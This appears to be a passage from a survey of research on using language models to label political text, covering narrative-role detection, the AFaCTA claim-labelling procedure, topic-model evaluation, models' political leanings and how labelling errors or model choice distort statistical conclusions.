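Other researchers have since tried most of the remedies that Stammbach and colleagues suggested. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, tested six newer models on 100 American news articles about climate change. The models had to choose each article's main hero, villain and victim from a fixed list of ten categories, with the option of answering "None". The researchers averaged the F1 score over the categories, so that rare ones counted as much as common ones. A guesser like the one in the fracking test, which always chooses the most common category, therefore scores only 0.08 for heroes, 0.08 for villains and 0.14 for victims.

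The two best models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about 0.36 for heroes, 0.53 for villains and 0.46 for victims. That is far better than guessing, but the articles were clear enough for people to do well. Four annotators had agreement of 0.76 for heroes, 0.67 for villains and 0.81 for victims on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance. The weaker models relied on stereotypes, choosing environmental activists as heroes and pollution as the villain even though these were rarely right. One of them, Mixtral, did worse than guessing on villains.

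Adding solved examples to the prompt had mixed results. When Otmakhova and Frermann gave GPT-4o five examples, its score for heroes rose from 0.33 to 0.41 but its score for villains fell from 0.45 to 0.36, apparently because it overused the categories in the examples. Examples helped more in *Heroes, Villains, and Victims*, a 2025 study by Steinbach, Yüzüncüoglu and colleagues of UN Security Council debates on women, peace and security. The models had to mark every phrase that referred to a hero, villain or victim. Including two annotated speeches in the prompt raised the overall F1 from 0.52 to 0.61 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and from 0.43 to 0.48 for a Llama 3 model.

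Like GPT-3, DeepSeek-R1 finds too many roles. Without examples, it found 76% of the heroes, but only 39% of the phrases it marked as heroes were correct. With examples, 48% were correct. A RoBERTa classifier that Steinbach and colleagues fine-tuned on 44 labelled speeches did better overall, with an F1 of 0.69, though they scored it under slightly different rules. All these numbers are uncertain because the test set was five speeches containing four villains, and the annotators' agreement before they discussed their labels was only 0.38.

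Models do much better when the people and groups to classify are already marked. *SemEval 2025 Task 10* (Piskorski, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition whose organisers marked them in news articles about climate change and the war in Ukraine. Each person or group had a main role (protagonist, antagonist or innocent) and at least one of 22 finer roles, such as "tyrant", "deceiver" or "scapegoat". *Fane at SemEval-2025 Task 10* (2025) describes an entry that used only zero-shot prompts. With o1, it got 89.4% of the main roles right in English, compared with 95% for the winning team, which had fine-tuned several models, and 29% for random guessing.

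So a model from 2024 could usually tell a hero from a villain once it knew which person to consider. The earlier tests were probably hard largely because they also required choosing the person and recognising when a role was empty, which the competition did not. The finer roles remained hard, and the same entry got the complete label right for only 34.5% of the English cases, compared with 41.3% for the winner. People find these distinctions hard too, with agreement of 0.46 between the English annotators.

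Zero-shot accuracy also depends on the language. Mahmoud, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on an earlier version of the same data in *Entity Framing and Role Portrayal in the News*. It got 83% of main roles right in English but only 63% in Hindi. A much smaller model they fine-tuned on all five languages in the dataset got 69% in English and 70% in Hindi, so training data was still worth having for Hindi, though not for English.

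The SemEval entry offers some evidence on the question the Disney test left open. Its developers replaced each article with a summary and asked GPT-4o for the roles again. With summaries that kept the article's slant, it got 95% of main roles right, slightly more than the 93% with the full text. With neutral summaries it got 69%. If GPT-4o had been answering mainly from what it already knew about famous people, removing the slant should have made little difference. Changes to the instructions had less effect. Telling the model it was an expert, defining the roles or asking for a reason changed main-role accuracy by at most five percentage points, or four or five answers in a development set of about 90.

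Bias is harder to fix with a better prompt. Steinbach and colleagues found that their RoBERTa classifier often labelled women as victims without justification. In a passage about a plan to combat sexual violence within the armed forces, DeepSeek-R1 labelled the armed forces as heroes. Its stated reason was that the military justice system was part of the government's efforts. Such errors do not cancel out over thousands of texts, because they all favour the same kinds of actor.

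Das, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) nevertheless drew on Stammbach and colleagues' prompt in *A Structured Clustering Approach for Inducing Media Narratives* to label roles in 4,000 articles about immigration and gun control. They ran an open model, which avoids the fees that worried the GPT-3 team. Two annotators scored the labels out of 5, with one point each for finding all the characters, grouping them correctly, assigning the right roles, identifying the stance and inventing nothing. The labels scored 4.0 for immigration and 4.73 for gun control. As in the Disney test, people judged whether to accept the model's answer, which is an easier standard to meet than matching a label that somebody chose independently.

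Das and colleagues acknowledge that three roles are a limited way to describe characters. *IRON-Meme* (2026), a test that uses internet memes, adds six more: sage, fool, charmer, monster, winner and loser. A meme that mocks a politician as stupid may have a fool and no villain, but a model prompted only for the villain is likely to return the politician's name.

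## When can a language model label political text in place of an expert?

In the studies of narrative roles, researchers scored models against existing human labels. A researcher with new texts has no such labels and needs another way to tell which of a model's answers to trust. Ni and colleagues tested one in AFaCTA, a procedure for finding factual claims in political speeches. The researcher prompts a language model about each sentence in several ways, keeps the label if all the answers agree, and has a human expert decide if they differ.

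### Verifiable or worth checking

AFaCTA counts a fact as verifiable if the sentence stating it is specific enough to guide a fact-checker. "Birmingham is small" is not verifiable because it gives no standard of size. Adding "in population size, compared to London" makes it verifiable, because a fact-checker then knows which two numbers to look up.

Whether a claim is worth checking is a separate question from whether it can be verified. One tweet in an existing COVID-19 dataset accuses Democrats and the media of using the virus to scare people. Annotators labelled it as worth checking, though no evidence could settle what the accused intended. They labelled another tweet, which reported that Italy's prime minister had announced a national lockdown, as not worth checking, though anyone could verify it. Ni and colleagues chose verifiability because an annotator can judge it from the sentence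 and a little context.

Whether a statement is verifiable can also be unclear. The experts accepted a governor's promise to "fix the darn roads" as verifiable. They rejected another speaker's claim that a vaccination plan was an "outrageous breach of our federal law", partly because the speaker named no law.

### How AFaCTA votes

The procedure has three steps, worth one vote each:

1. The model says whether the sentence contains objective information, answering only yes or no.
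2. The model separates the objective from the subjective content, extracts the underlying fact, and reasons about whether someone could verify it.
3. The model writes one argument that the sentence contains objective information and another that it does not. It then judges the debate twice, with the arguments in opposite orders, and each judgment counts for half a vote.

The order of the arguments changes because models tend to favour an argument based on where it appears. Two small open models, Llama 2 13B and Zephyr 7B, gave inconsistent judgments in at least 97% of cases when the order changed, which made them useless for this purpose.

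AFaCTA labels a sentence a factual claim if it gets more than 1.5 of the 3 votes. For example, Alaska's governor said after a series of storms, "We are so thankful that we haven't suffered any loss of life." In the second step, GPT-4 left out the gratitude and extracted the fact that nobody had died, which official records could confirm. If GPT-4 also answered yes in the first step, and in the debate chose the argument for objectivity in only one of the two orders, the total would be 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. AFaCTA would then label the sentence a claim, but send it to a human because the vote wasn't unanimous.

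The paper prints two arguments from GPT-4 that are meant to be about this sentence, but both discuss a different one, about disaster declarations. The printed judgment still favours objectivity. Unless this is a printing mistake, GPT-4 reached the correct answer by examining a different sentence, and a count of votes would not reveal that.

### The test on governors' speeches

Ni and colleagues built a dataset called PoliClaim from governors' annual addresses. Its test set has 816 sentences from four speeches given in 2022, and 521 of them contain a factual claim. Two PhD students labelled every sentence separately and then settled their disagreements by discussion. Their agreement before the discussion was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

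κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of sentences on which the two agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The accuracy figures imply that they agreed on 698 sentences, or 85.5%. Since about 64% of the sentences are claims, the two would agree on about 54% by chance (0.64² + 0.36²), and the formula gives roughly 0.69.

The table shows how often GPT-4 and the experts' original labels matched the final ones.

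| | All 816 sentences | 398 with unanimous votes | 418 with split votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.3% | 98.5% | 74.6% |
| Experts, on average | 92.8% | 94.9% | 90.8% |

GPT-4 made six errors on the unanimous sentences, while an expert working alone made about 20. The two experts determined the right answers by discussion, so GPT-4 could not beat them as a pair. On the split sentences, it made 106 errors, far more than either expert.

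Accepting the unanimous labels would leave the experts with 49% fewer sentences to label, which Ni and colleagues count as saving roughly half of the experts' time. The time saved is probably less, because those sentences were also easier for people. The experts disagreed on about 10% of them, compared with 18% of the others.

Unanimity was less reliable with GPT-3.5, whose unanimous labels were right 90.4% of the time, while the experts were right 93.8% of the time on the same sentences. A researcher therefore has to retest the method with each new model.

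GPT-4's unanimous labels were also good enough to train a smaller model, RoBERTa. Classifiers trained on them did almost as well as classifiers trained on a set in which experts had labelled the sentences where GPT-4's labels disagreed. Classifiers trained on GPT-4's own labels for those sentences did much worse.

### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

AFaCTA's success depends on asking the model different questions about each sentence. When Ni and colleagues asked GPT-4 the same question 11 times, with some randomness in its answers, the answers all agreed on 58% of the sentences, but only 84% of those unanimous answers were right. A single direct answer was right on 85.5% of all the sentences. Repeating a question can reveal random errors but not mistakes that the model makes every time.

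Different questions can share a weakness too. All of AFaCTA's prompts include only the sentence being labeled and the ones immediately before and after it. One governor said that "it" was the result of great investment decisions, referring to a pension fund's returns mentioned much earlier. Without that context, GPT-4's answers unanimously rejected a verifiable claim. Its answers also unanimously accepted a line that does little more than name Colorado mountains, apparently because place names look like facts.

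On harder questions, self-agreement can be nearly uninformative about accuracy. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed repeated answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the cases, and in 48% of those its usual answer was wrong. Governors' speeches are much easier to label, so these figures don't estimate AFaCTA's error rate, but they do show that researchers cannot assume the 98.5% holds for another task. High confidence was similarly misleading in the knowledge-base study, where most high-confidence verdicts on debate claims were wrong.

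A second model can catch some of these errors, but not all. According to *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen consistently got wrong in the same way. However, Ding found in an exploratory test that smaller GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain.

### Rating topics

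Some expert judgments are less clear-cut than deciding whether a sentence contains a fact. Social scientists often use topic models, statistical programs that sort a collection of texts into topics, each represented by a list of typical words. An expert then decides whether the lists make sense. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2023), Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues had ChatGPT judge 300 topics that people had already evaluated.

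In one task, ChatGPT rated how related the words in a list were, from 1 to 3. "Health, hospital, medicare, welfare, insure" should get a 3, and "horses, zurich, race, dog, canal" a 1. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.59 with human ratings, where 1 means that both rank the lists in the same order. The best older formula, which measures how often the words occur together in other texts, reached 0.44. The correlation between groups of human raters was 0.65, so ChatGPT was close to the practical limit.

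In the other task, ChatGPT had to find the word that did not belong in a list, such as "game" in "water, area, river, park, miles, game". It found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they succeeded on different topics. Its results therefore correlated with people's at only 0.36, slightly below the older formulas at 0.40, so it was not a substitute for the human annotators despite its similar accuracy.

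A topic model also needs a person to choose the number of topics in advance. The researchers ran 20 versions with between 20 and 400 topics on each of two collections, Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills. They first had ChatGPT rate each topic's word list, but the versions with the highest-rated lists did not best match human categories.

ChatGPT was better at helping to choose the number of topics when it read documents instead of word lists. It labelled the ten most typical documents in each sampled topic, and the researchers preferred versions in which documents in the same topic got the same label. For the bills, which people had sorted into 21 categories, this method chose 20 topics, while the method using word lists had chosen 100. That result overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had used the bills to develop their prompt. The prompt also specified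 broad or narrow topics and listed some of the human categories as examples. ChatGPT could therefore help find a suitable number of topics once a person had decided what kind to look for.

### Political leanings

A language model's own political leanings could bias how it labels political text. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) studied these leanings in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, using data from smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. The data contain about 100,000 comments in which candidates for the national parliament explained their positions on some 200 questions.

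ChatGPT's answers to the smartvote survey were closest to those of Green Liberal Party candidates. The model also did not represent other parties well. Its answers for the centre-left SP and the right-wing SVP both agreed, in nearly the same words, that the state should do more for equal educational opportunity.

The team then trained Llama 3, an open model, on pairs of comments about the same question in the same language. One comment came from the party named in the prompt and the other from a different party. The training minimized

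*L* = *L*(imitation) + *λ* *L*(contrast), where *L*(contrast) = −ln( *r* / (1 + *r*) )

The first term rewards the model for reproducing the named party's comment. In the second, *r* is the odds the model gives that comment divided by the odds it gives the other party's, and *λ* sets the weight of the contrast. If the two comments are equally likely, *r* is 1 and the contrast term is 0.69. If the named party's comment has four times the odds of the other party's, the term falls to 0.22.

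The trained model's answers for different parties had about half as many words in common as ChatGPT's did. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.24 for ChatGPT. Human evaluators preferred its answers in around 60% of comparisons, mostly for their accuracy, though the answers were often slightly less nuanced.

ChatGPT's MAUVE score rose to 0.49 when the prompt included a few examples. This suggests that its answers were alike partly because it lacked guidance about Swiss parties, so a bland answer on behalf of the SVP is weaker evidence of political bias than the survey result.

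In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Stammbach later looked for the source of such leanings with Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues. They sampled the training data of three families of open models and used two other language models to classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Most documents were neutral, but every dataset had between 1.7 and 6.3 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones.

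Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data had an average correlation of 0.88 with the positions the models expressed. Ceron and colleagues say that this does not establish causation. It is also weak evidence that each model's positions came from its own training data, because the main training datasets correlated at 0.96 with one another. A model's positions would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well.

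A political leaning in a model's writing does not necessarily bias its labels, but the classifier in this study missed left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. On American news articles labelled by people, it recognised 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, and often labelled the rest neutral. If a left-wing and a right-wing newspaper each published 100 slanted articles, the classifier would find about 59 in the first and 75 in the second, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the right-wing paper was more partisan.

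### How labelling errors change conclusions

Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* to show why uneven errors are so harmful. They created 10,000 imaginary patient records in which a drug made a side effect more likely, with a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds scale. Three simulated annotators then labelled the records.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
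|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly missed side effects in treated patients | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly missed side effects in untreated patients | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the best estimate. GPT-3 tended to name a villain where there was none. If it made this error more often with one newspaper than another, it could distort a comparison between them in the same way.

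Using a model's labels can also change the conclusions of real studies. Yang and Wang replaced the human labels in a study of Russian state television, which had found that broadcasts tended to credit officials for good economic news. Labels from some models reproduced the finding, while labels from others suggested that officials were more likely to get the blame for bad news. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes how a model that labels too many opinions as neutral makes the public look less polarized than it is.

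Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured the problem across 37 labelling tasks, 18 models and 2,361 hypotheses. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with model labels, and checked whether the results agreed in statistical significance and direction. They call a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model or prompt "LLM hacking", whether intended or not.

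Labels from the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. These figures weight hypotheses with and without a real effect equally. With labels from GPT-4o, the study's best model, 26% of the hypotheses without a real effect appeared to have a significant one, while 32% of the real effects were missed and another 4% reversed direction. Even accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. Errors were most common near the usual significance threshold of *p* = 0.05, where a second team of human coders would probably change some conclusions too.

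Deliberate misuse was easy, because for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers commit to an analysis using the next model to be released, so that they cannot try it out first.

Of the remedies Baumann and colleagues tested, collecting 1,000 human labels and ignoring the model worked best for honest researchers, reducing wrong conclusions to about 20%. However, the comparison favours human labels because the study treated them as free of error and removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Experts in the AFaCTA study disagreed on 14% of sentences.

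Other remedies use a human-labelled sample to correct the model's results. In the simplest case, suppose a model labels 30% of all sentences as claims. Experts relabel a random sample and find that the model's rate there is five points too high, so the corrected estimate is 25%. The regression methods that Baumann and colleagues tested use the same idea. They brought the false positive rate down to or near the intended 5%, but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected labels. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that keeping the model's probability for each label, instead of only its top choice, can make this kind of correction more efficient.

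One of these methods, design-based supervised learning, requires every text to have a known, nonzero chance of being labeled by a human. AFaCTA as designed does not meet that condition, because experts never see the sentences on which all the votes agree. If experts also labeled a small random sample of those sentences, AFaCTA would save less time, but researchers could estimate and correct for the errors in the unanimous labels.
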